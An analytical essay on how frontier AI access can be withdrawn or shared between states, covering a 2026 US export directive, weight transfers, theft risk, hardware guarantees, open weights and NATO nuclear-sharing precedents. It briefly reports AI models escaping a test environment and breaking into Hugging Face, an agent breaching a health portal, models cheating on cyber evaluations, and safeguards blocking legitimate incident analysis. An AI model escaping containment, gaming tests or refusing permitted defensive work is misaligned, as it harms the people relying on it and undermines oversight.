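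One episode can't establish how often Washington will do this, but a simple calculation shows why a short outage may still matter. Suppose access is worth 1 a year, the recipient values each year at nine-tenths of the one before, and after the first year there is a probability h each year that access ends for good. The total value is then

1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − h))

The value is 10 with no risk, about 5.3 if h is 0.1, and about 3.6 if h is 0.2. An 18-day outage removes about a twentieth of one year's access, so the direct loss in June was small for most users. The larger effect is on a foreign government's current estimate of h.

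How far that belief should move is debatable. Washington gave security reasons, did not single out any ally, and restored the general model in under three weeks. But it acted against friendly states three days after the launch, and its closest partners could not get an exemption. A rival that had closed its own AI programme in exchange for access would have less goodwill and would presumably expect worse treatment. The formula also leaves out coercion, since a provider that can end access may get concessions just by mentioning that it could.

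The way Anthropic carried out the order may also have helped foreign users. The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so it cut off American customers too, which probably added to the pressure to lift the order. A provider with reliable identity checks could cut off one country with much less disruption to its home market. Security officials would have good reasons to want better identity checks, but those checks would also make foreign access easier to revoke.

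### Approval lists and the UK's testers

Lifting the formal controls did not give allies equal access. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. In early July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

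Informal approval can be harder for a foreign government to deal with than an export order, which at least has a text and a legal basis that lawyers can challenge. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August to keep its framework for vetting frontier models secret from everyone except a select group of companies. An ally that can't read the criteria can't tell whether it meets them or whether a refusal was based on them.

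In September, Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its new model, Mythos 5.1, which the company had made available only to a set of US organisations. The institute, a government body founded in 2023, examines frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers, and had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the sole reviewer of frontier AI.

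A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes this to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Mint, the senior official explained that the companies are American and that Washington applies this policy to every new frontier model. The White House wanted time to secure US systems first.

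That is a reasonable aim for a government whose networks a new model might expose. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to offer such models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. But allies' networks are exposed too. Australian officials had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June. If the American review takes up most of the time before release, attackers may use the model against an ally before the ally's own testers have seen it.

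The institute did keep some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the US administration had dropped its request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The institute still has no right to this access, which depends on companies being willing to share their models and Washington allowing them to.

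The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government has since put an extra £120 million into the institute, announced on 24 October. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree an international AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting from around the start of December 2026, notes that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. A pact could include rules on access, but Britain would be asking the American government to limit a power it had used twice that year.

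### Making access harder to withdraw

The most obvious remedy is a notice period. Ninety minutes is too short for a bank to move its work to another model, so a contract could require ninety days' notice. This would help when a provider retires a model or raises its prices. It would work badly in the June case, because if a model really does expose American networks to hostile intelligence services, a long notice period gives those services time to exploit it. Washington would insist on an exception for emergencies and would decide what counted as one. Notice would be even less help to a state that gave up its own programme, since rebuilding one would probably take years.

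A more useful clause might require the provider to narrow the service before ending it. The classifier Anthropic trained in June did roughly this. It blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own figures, and left the rest of the model running. Such a clause would have sent the disputed requests to an older model while the two sides argued. It works only if the dangerous function can be isolated, so it would fail against a jailbreak that unlocked everything at once.

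Contracts have a different weakness, which is that they bind Anthropic but not Washington. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, but Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and no damages clause would persuade a company to risk those. A business might accept a refund for the lost weeks, but a government that relied on the model to defend its power grid would still have spent those weeks without the model.

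The law gave customers little protection either, even though the legal basis for the directive was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to one expert, the Commerce Department had never used before. Specialists pointed out that developers generally don't export AI models but let customers use them remotely, which the export regulations do not control. Six days after the directive, Congressman Sam Liccardo pressed Lutnick on this new use of the law in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A court might eventually have agreed with these doubts, but Anthropic had complied on the evening of the directive. An agreement between governments would at least bind the government that issues such directives, though it would face the commitment problem again.

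Servers on the recipient's soil would keep the service running if an undersea cable failed, and local courts and police could reach the machines. But News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the directive as requiring a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)", and the directive covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Under those terms, a British official would have needed a licence whether the server was in London or Virginia. Local hosting might even strengthen Washington's legal position, because remote access may fall outside export law, whereas sending a copy of the weights to a data centre abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. Seizing the machines would gain the host government little unless it had the encryption keys, and giving it the keys would come close to handing over the weights.

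Guaranteed computing capacity protects against rationing, but it doesn't secure any particular model against an order from Washington. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, which reprints a UK government text, describes a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The credits fix how much the laboratory can use, but in a repeat of June it could spend them only on whatever models remained available.

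Capacity that the recipient owns is more secure. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* records that ministers from the two countries agreed on 12 November to explore closer cooperation on hosting national computing infrastructure. A country's own chips can't run Fable 5 without Anthropic's consent, but they can run models whose weights are already public. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported at the end of June that China was releasing open-weight models to rival Opus 4.8. Anthropic's foreign customers still had Opus 4.8 during the outage, so a government running an open model on its own chips might have fared about as well in those 18 days, and a second directive could not have taken that model away.

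## Handing over the model weights

A government that held the weights of Fable 5 could have kept running the model on its own computers throughout the June outage, though Washington could have stopped Anthropic from sending that government updates. This independence would make a lagging state want a copy and a leading state hesitate to grant one.

### What a copy is good for

A copy of the weights allows private use, so a power company could search its control software for flaws without sending anything to the provider. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this among the benefits of open weights, along with use where the internet is unreliable. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes the weights of its own models. They also list a risk, which is that the developer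 can no longer see how the model is used and so cannot detect abuse, but for a government that wants independence, this privacy is part of the benefit.

The holder can also retrain the model for its own language, laws or armed forces. Ukraine chose Gemma, a model whose weights Google publishes, as the base for its national language model. A Ukrainian statement in a Tony Blair Institute report equates sovereignty with "owning the adaptation layer", meaning the changes a country makes to someone else's model.

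Local control can matter most in an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The company then got useful results from a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai.

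Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. A provider that hands over a copy therefore has to rely on the recipient's judgement about which refusals to keep.

A state that receives model weights also needs chips to run them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale deployment often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. Chips are also getting scarcer relative to demand. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A state that received weights during a shortage might still lack the chips, which are the more expensive part of what it needs.

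The recipient also gets the weights without the people who built the model, so its own engineers have to spread the model across many machines, keep it running and find its faults. Tse and colleagues note that when a provider fixes a flaw in a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once, but each holder of a copy has to install it separately. If relations break down, the provider may not supply fixes at all.

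### Why the transfer is permanent

At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The recipient can make perfect copies at almost no cost and store them where the provider won't look. If relations sour and the recipient agrees to delete the model, inspectors can watch technicians wipe every drive the inspectors know about, but they can't prove that no other copy exists. With a missile battery, the provider can compare what comes back with what it delivered.

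This permanence makes the offer believable. In the worked bargain, an advance transfer helped the lagging state only if the leader couldn't take it back, and weights meet that condition better than most things a state could offer. But the leader also can't undo the transfer if it discovers a year later that the model is much better at designing weapons than anyone realised, or if a coup replaces the recipient's government with a hostile one.

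### Public release and the private copy

If the weights are released publicly, the lagging state doesn't depend on anyone's later goodwill. It can download the model and test it the same day. The weights can't leak, because everyone already has them. The state still has to trust that training left no hidden flaw or planted behaviour in the model, but many outside researchers will help to check.

Public release of the weights is a poorly targeted concession. If a leading state releases them in exchange for one rival's restraint, the rival narrows the gap with the leader but gains no advantage over its neighbours, because they and criminals get the same file at the same time.

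Giving a single government an unmonitored copy solves that problem, but the copy is just as hard to take back. The recipient has an advantage over the rest of the world for as long as it keeps the file to itself. But the provider has to trust the intentions of that government and its successors, as well as its computer security. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in a commentary that closed developers invest vast resources in preventing the theft of their weights (CNAS, 2024). A private transfer puts a copy of those weights behind the recipient's defences, which may be weaker.

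The recipient, in turn, worries that the provider may have tampered with the weights. Comparing its copy's answers with those of the hosted version would show whether it had received a weaker model, but probably wouldn't reveal a planted behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. If the transfer is secret, the recipient can't ask researchers around the world to help look for one.

### Licensed sites and the risk of theft

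Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a more guarded arrangement. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. Member states could use the models through an API, or a licensed public or private body in each country could receive the weights. That body could adapt the model and sell access to it domestically. An international agency would monitor the body to prevent copying and to stop it from training dangerous abilities into the model.

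Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that supplies low-enriched uranium to power stations and is monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. The comparison works better for the institutions than for the material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and find that some is missing, but a thief can copy a model file and leave the original in place. Low-enriched uranium also needs considerably more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas model weights are ready to use.

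A member state could find this offer fairly credible, because if the provider broke the agreement, the host government could take over the site and keep running the model, provided the weights there were usable. The provider would have to accept that possibility and trust both the host and the inspectors. Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions and notify or consult allies, and he would exclude adversaries because of the risk of espionage. His scheme therefore suits Britain or Japan better than it suits China in Justen's thought experiment.

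Every extra site gives thieves another target. Suppose nine sites hold the weights and each has a 2% chance per year of losing them to a thief. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁹ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. One theft is enough, since the thief then has the same file as all nine sites. Over five years the chance rises to about 60%.

The independence assumption matters much less than the assumed 2% risk per site. If all nine sites shared a weakness and were always breached together, the yearly chance of a theft would be only 2%, and however the thefts are related, it can't exceed 18%, the sum of the nine separate risks. At 4% per site, the yearly chance of at least one theft is about 31%. Uneven security also raises the risk, and a competent attacker would look for the weakest site. If eight sites cut their risk to 1% but the ninth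 stood at 20%, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 26%.

The public evidence casts doubt on whether 2% is realistic when the thief is a state. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met even SL3, the grade likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff, and that protection against a determined state requires SL4 or SL5. Security has improved since then. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the protection of its weights, but it designed the new standard mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and the standard does not cover the most capable state programmes.

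Reaching the top security grades would change how these companies work. At secure government facilities, Belfield writes, officials vet employees' finances and private lives, staff work in cramped windowless rooms, and nobody brings in a personal phone. He doubts that companies would accept this unless the government required it of all of them and helped them do it. Under his scheme, nine host countries would each have to maintain this level of security, and the weights would be only as safe as they were in the least careful country.

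### The Atoms for Peace precedent

Governments have spread a dangerous technology under promises of peaceful use before. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in the 1950s, the United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training. Belfield notes that Eisenhower first suggested an international "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material, and that this proposal eventually became the IAEA. The material ended up in many countries, with inspectors visiting it, rather than in a single guarded store.

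India is the usual example of how sharing nuclear technology can go wrong. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and called the test a peaceful explosion. The suppliers could stop further help, but they couldn't take back the plutonium or what Indian scientists had learned.

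Writers disagree about the programme's overall effect. Leonard Weiss, a former US Senate aide who worked on non-proliferation law, argued in 2003 that it helped some countries build more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had. The same year, Peter Lavoy acknowledged that it spread nuclear know-how but credited it with the inspections and norms that later limited proliferation. Neither side can know what would have happened without the programme. The Soviet Union and others might have sold reactors on looser terms.

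The statistical studies don't agree either. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) linked the danger to a narrower class of help, such as enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapons-grade material. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire the bomb, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. Causation is hard to establish in all these studies because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor.

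Kroenig's distinction is probably the most useful one for weights. Getting from a research reactor to a bomb takes several difficult steps, which give inspectors time to notice. Frontier weights are more like an enrichment plant, because they give the recipient the capability itself. The precedent is therefore more reassuring for a provider that shares a narrow medical model than for one that shares its best general model.

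### Controlled deployment

The main design for controlled deployment is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds a small security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the provider's chips would encrypt the weights before releasing them, so that only particular chips in the recipient's data centre could decrypt them. Those chips would do so inside their enclosures and run the model only under agreed rules, for example with its safeguards in place.

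Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think such sharing could be impossible to retract and that the recipient could use the model in full privacy. Whether the sharing is irreversible depends on who can change the chips' rules. A provider with sole control of those rules, or of a licence that the chips had to renew, could end access at any time, so the recipient would have little more than hosted access on its own soil. Splitting that control among several states could prevent this. The recipient would also need a supply of approved replacement chips, because a model locked to particular machines becomes unusable when the last of them wears out.

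The provider's risk depends on the enclosure around the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes two levels of protection. If the aim is only to check how someone has used a chip, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough. If the chip holds a secret, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can extract the keys. This second requirement is demanding because the recipient owns the building and could spend years working on a chip that was stolen or falsely reported as broken.

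Model weights are hard to protect because a single failure may be enough to expose them. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspectors who examine one in every thousand finished devices have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. That would be a useful deterrent to a state that needed thousands of unlocked chips to train a forbidden model. But they also note that extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device, which the same inspection has a 0.1% chance of catching. Protection would have to depend mostly on other checks, such as cameras in the factory and random allocation of chips to customers.

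Both sides also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-running suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a state offered American chips would presumably have that suspicion in mind. They suggest that rival blocs could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own security processor and enclosure, with one enclosure inside the other, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. A state outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as it didn't expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable, perhaps raising the security overhead from 5% to 10%.

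Controlled deployment would give each side most of what it wants, but it is the least ready of the four forms. Even *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours open models governed through hardware, concedes that full governance by the chip itself is not yet available on most hardware. Aarne and Petrie believe a basic version could scale up fairly quickly but a very secure one would take longer. If a leader offered controlled deployment now, the lagging state would have to accept a promise about unfinished chips.

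### How quickly a copy loses value

Even a copy of the weights that nobody can take away falls behind as newer models come out. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate of the lag was about three months.

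The index suggests that a government given GPT-5's weights on release day would have kept its advantage over models with published weights for roughly eight months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without its weights, scores 150. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 151.6, though the margins of error overlap.

Suppose a leader hands over its newest model once a year while progress is steady and open models stay four months behind. Each model it delivers would be better than the best open model for four months, then worse for the next eight. The leader would have to deliver a new model at least every four months to keep the recipient ahead of what anyone can download.

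Some evidence points to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. At that lag, two deliveries a year might nearly be enough for those capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, puts the gap on Epoch's index at three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1, but warns that the standard tests run models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools they train with. If the true lag is eight months, a recipient of yearly deliveries would still be behind the open models for a third of the year.

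Even a recipient that stayed ahead of the free models could fall behind the leader, so it would need a right to successive models to keep its share of power. That right is a promise, which brings back the commitment problem, because the leader could withhold the next model even though it couldn't take back those already delivered. The recipient would still be better off than a state with hosted access. If a delivery failed to arrive, it would have a recent model and an early warning that the bargain was breaking down. The warning would help only if the recipient had kept enough chips and engineers to restart its own programme.

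Aarne and Petrie consider enforcing the right with chips that prevent a developer from deploying a new model until it has shared the model with named parties. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in escrow, and they expect states to rely on pressure outside the hardware instead. The developer might charge a market price for each copy.

### Open weights as a spread of power

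Public release is the only one of the four forms that already happens on a large scale, and its supporters defend it partly as a way of spreading power. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower the cost of entering the market and let more people influence how AI is built, tested and governed. An industry letter, posted by Nvidia as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* and also by Microsoft (2026), adds that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the chips those customers would need.

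The June directive made their argument more persuasive abroad. In February, CNAS (2026) had already described many countries as hedging against Washington restricting access or using their dependence as leverage. After the directive, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

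Critics reply that open weights also spread power to people who will misuse it. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warned in *Geopolitical considerations* that rival states could build open models into their military and intelligence work. Tse and colleagues think well-resourced actors will account for most misuse of the largest models, because those models are expensive to run and adapt. This offers some reassurance about lone criminals but not about states, and it may not last. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

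*Beyond the Binary* takes a middle position, in which the openness of each release depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This is a sensible safety policy, but it limits how much open release can do to balance power, because the models most likely to fail the assessment are the ones that would matter most to a lagging state.

Another objection is that recipients only exchange one dependence for another. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* makes this argument about Europe's adoption of Chinese models. Lawfare compares such models to Ethiopia's Chinese-built telephone network, where the government had to bring in a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is loose, because a downloaded model runs without its maker, unlike a telephone network, which needs its supplier for parts and repairs. It applies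 better to countries that build on one family of models and come to need the next version.

Many countries are in that position. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes the Sovereign AI Index, which tracks 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. According to CNAS (2026), which publishes the index, most national models with a disclosed base are adapted from foreign open-weight models. Three-fifths of those bases are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Yet when Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Epoch AI recorded it as available only through an API, and governments that had built on Llama had no right to Muse Spark's weights.

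China's supply is uncertain too. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI would go through simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing. The ministries allowed a month for comment on the draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that they required companies to register covered exports immediately.

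*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), an October commentary on what the draft means for AI sovereignty, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The change may turn out to be smaller than that. Colville asks whether automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new means of control, and the draft allows either. But it fits the direction that *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described in August, in which basic models are released freely, frontier models are reviewed first, and the most sensitive models are kept in China. A government that downloaded Kimi K3 last summer can keep it whatever Beijing decides, but Moonshot and the Chinese state will determine whether it can download the successor.

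## Sharing military capability

A state that fears attack may care less about having a frontier model than about what one could do for its own armed forces or its enemy's. A state that leads in AI could address that concern without handing over weights, by sharing weapons, defences or intelligence, or by promising to fight on the other state's side.

### What a leader could share

If a leading country uses its best model to find flaws in the software that runs an ally's power grid and sends the ally the fixes, the ally keeps them even if the two governments later fall out. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports a small example of such fixes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are now public. Those fixes would still work if OpenAI closed ENISA's account,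 but the agency would need a model again to look for more flaws.

An offensive tool, such as a program that exploits one flaw to break into a network, gives the recipient positive control until the network's owner repairs the flaw. The provider can speed up the repair by quietly telling the software's maker about the flaw, but it can't stop the tool from spreading. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

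Sharing a model that can write such tools lets the recipient make new ones as the old ones stop working. The leader then no longer controls whether the capability it shares is defensive or offensive.

Intelligence, such as a warning that a hostile state has broken into a ministry, is useful only while it is current, so the provider can end the benefit by stopping the supply. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, when it wanted Kyiv to negotiate.

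A country that promises to protect another does not hand over any military capability in advance. Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty commits members of the alliance, which includes the United States, Canada and most of Europe, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each member decides what help it considers necessary. *NATO 3.0 to Emerge at Ankara Summit Amid Fragile Unity*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reported that ambassadors had approved a declaration for the July 2026 summit reaffirming an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5. Meanwhile, the United States was reducing the forces behind that commitment. Axios' *Trump's Iran grudge hangs over NATO summit* (2026) reported around the same time that Washington had cut its Army combat brigades in Europe from four to three, cancelled the deployment of roughly 4,000 troops to Poland, and moved to reduce the jets, tankers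 and warships available to NATO in a crisis.

### One model for attack and defence

Attackers and defenders find software flaws in much the same way. A model reads the program, looks for an input that the programmers didn't expect, and runs the program to see whether that input lets an outsider in. A defender then repairs the flaw, while an attacker keeps it secret and develops a way to break in with it. A provider can try to filter out attackers, but defenders often need a working attack too, to prove that the flaw matters and that the repair works. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and later confirmed that MikroTik's fixes blocked attacks the team had seen in use.

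Some of the best public measurements of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one range, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model starts with a foothold inside the network and can process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in Anthropic's Mythos family, became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial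 equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so two equally capable versions of Mythos Preview would still show a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 about a quarter of the time.

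The ranges are also easier than many real targets. They have no staff watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, 2026) concludes that useful tests will probably need live defenders, which makes them much more expensive. AISI also reports on its *Blog* that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect cheating rather than the skill the testers wanted to measure.

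Sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. That weakens the claim that Mythos is unique, but it doesn't show that either model is harmless. The cyber-range results support a fairly narrow conclusion, that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has got it inside. Many hospitals and water companies run networks like this, and their governments would like to use such a model to find the weaknesses before an enemy does.

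### The Ankara dispute

According to Cybersecurity Italia's *Anthropic e l'AI al centro del vertice NATO* (2026), Germany was among the European allies that asked for Mythos as soon as Anthropic announced it, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test it. Anthropic widened access, but the June directive then cut it off. The White House also had OpenAI limit its newest model to a small group of approved American companies. NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington lifted the June controls.

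Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, relayed a Politico report that President Trump would arrive at the summit with unusual leverage because his government decides which allies get the most advanced models. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that any capability AI gives adversaries is also available to the allies if they move first. But the allies could not move first with the strongest American models without Washington's permission. Responding to complaints, a White House official said the administration was still working with allies on collective security.

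The summit's formal agenda left little room for the subject. Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială ar putea fi folosită de Donald Trump ca armă*, a Romanian account of the same report, notes that the agenda had a section on "emerging and disruptive technologies" and that experts expected the real discussion of AI to happen informally. Tabatabai (2026), in *Inside the NATO Summit in Ankara*, wrote afterwards that European security and defence spending had dominated, with leaders announcing a $50 billion effort to strengthen their arms industries. Washington was pressing the allies to spend 5% of national income on defence and could have tied access to that demand. But Politico's report described the leverage Trump held and doesn't show that he used it.

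European governments are trying to reduce that leverage. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* points to a 2025 agreement between Helsing, a German maker of software for weapons and military planning, and Mistral, the French developer that is Europe's closest rival to OpenAI. The two plan to build AI models into defence platforms, and they say Helsing's systems have already flown in fighter jets and in drones in Ukraine. This would give Europe positive control over some battlefield AI. But it doesn't by itself replace a model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does, and Mistral still relies on chips from the American company Nvidia.

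Meanwhile, the allies have bought more access to American AI. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reports that on 17 November OpenAI announced a deal to supply NATO with tools from Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. By OpenAI's count, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 full-length attempts at The Last Ones. OpenAI presents the work as defensive, but it also supplied Daybreak for the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, which has long taught offensive techniques. Participants there built and ran AI agents for cyber operations.

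NATO's access can end if either OpenAI or the US government withdraws it. A supplier's usage policy can also restrict what armed forces do with a model, and even the US government clashed with Anthropic in 2026.

### Who could fire the nuclear weapons

NATO's governments argued over a similar dependence in the 1950s and 1960s. West European leaders doubted that an American president would risk American cities to defend theirs, and some considered building nuclear weapons of their own. The United States wanted to reassure them without creating more nuclear powers, so it tried several ways of dividing control of nuclear weapons.

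Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles at bases in eastern England. The RAF crewed the missiles, and American officers kept custody of the warheads. A British officer had to turn one key to start the launch, and an American officer had to turn a second to arm the warhead, so neither government could use a Thor without the other.

NATO nuclear sharing, which continues today, gives the ally less. The United States keeps roughly 100 B61 bombs, by outside estimates, at air bases in Europe. American personnel guard them, and electronic locks stop anyone without the right code from arming them. In a war the president could release bombs to allied pilots, who would drop them from their own countries' aircraft. The host government could refuse to fly the mission, but it couldn't use a bomb without American approval or stop American forces elsewhere from striking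 the same target. Formal custody hasn't always meant real control. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Their alarm helped bring in the locks.

The Multilateral Force would have been a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Washington promoted it from 1963 mainly to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without a German arsenal. The plan kept an American veto over firing, and critics asked why the allies should pay for missiles they couldn't launch without the president's approval. The governments never settled how the European members would vote. France rejected the idea, Britain was lukewarm, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964.

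Britain got much more from the Polaris sale. It had cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak, and was counting on an American one, Skybolt. When Washington cancelled Skybolt in 1962, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead. Britain built the submarines and the warheads. It assigned the force to NATO but kept the right to use it alone when "supreme national interests" were at stake. It needed no American key or code to launch. Washington could have stopped sending parts and technical help, which would have weakened the force gradually.

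| Arrangement | Could the ally fire alone? | Could the ally stop the US from using these weapons? | What the ally needed from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | No | Yes | The warhead and the second key |
| NATO nuclear sharing | No | Only by refusing its aircraft or bases | The bombs and the codes |
| Multilateral Force (never built) | No | Never settled | Missiles and consent to fire |
| Polaris | Yes | Yes, since Britain held them | Parts and technical help |

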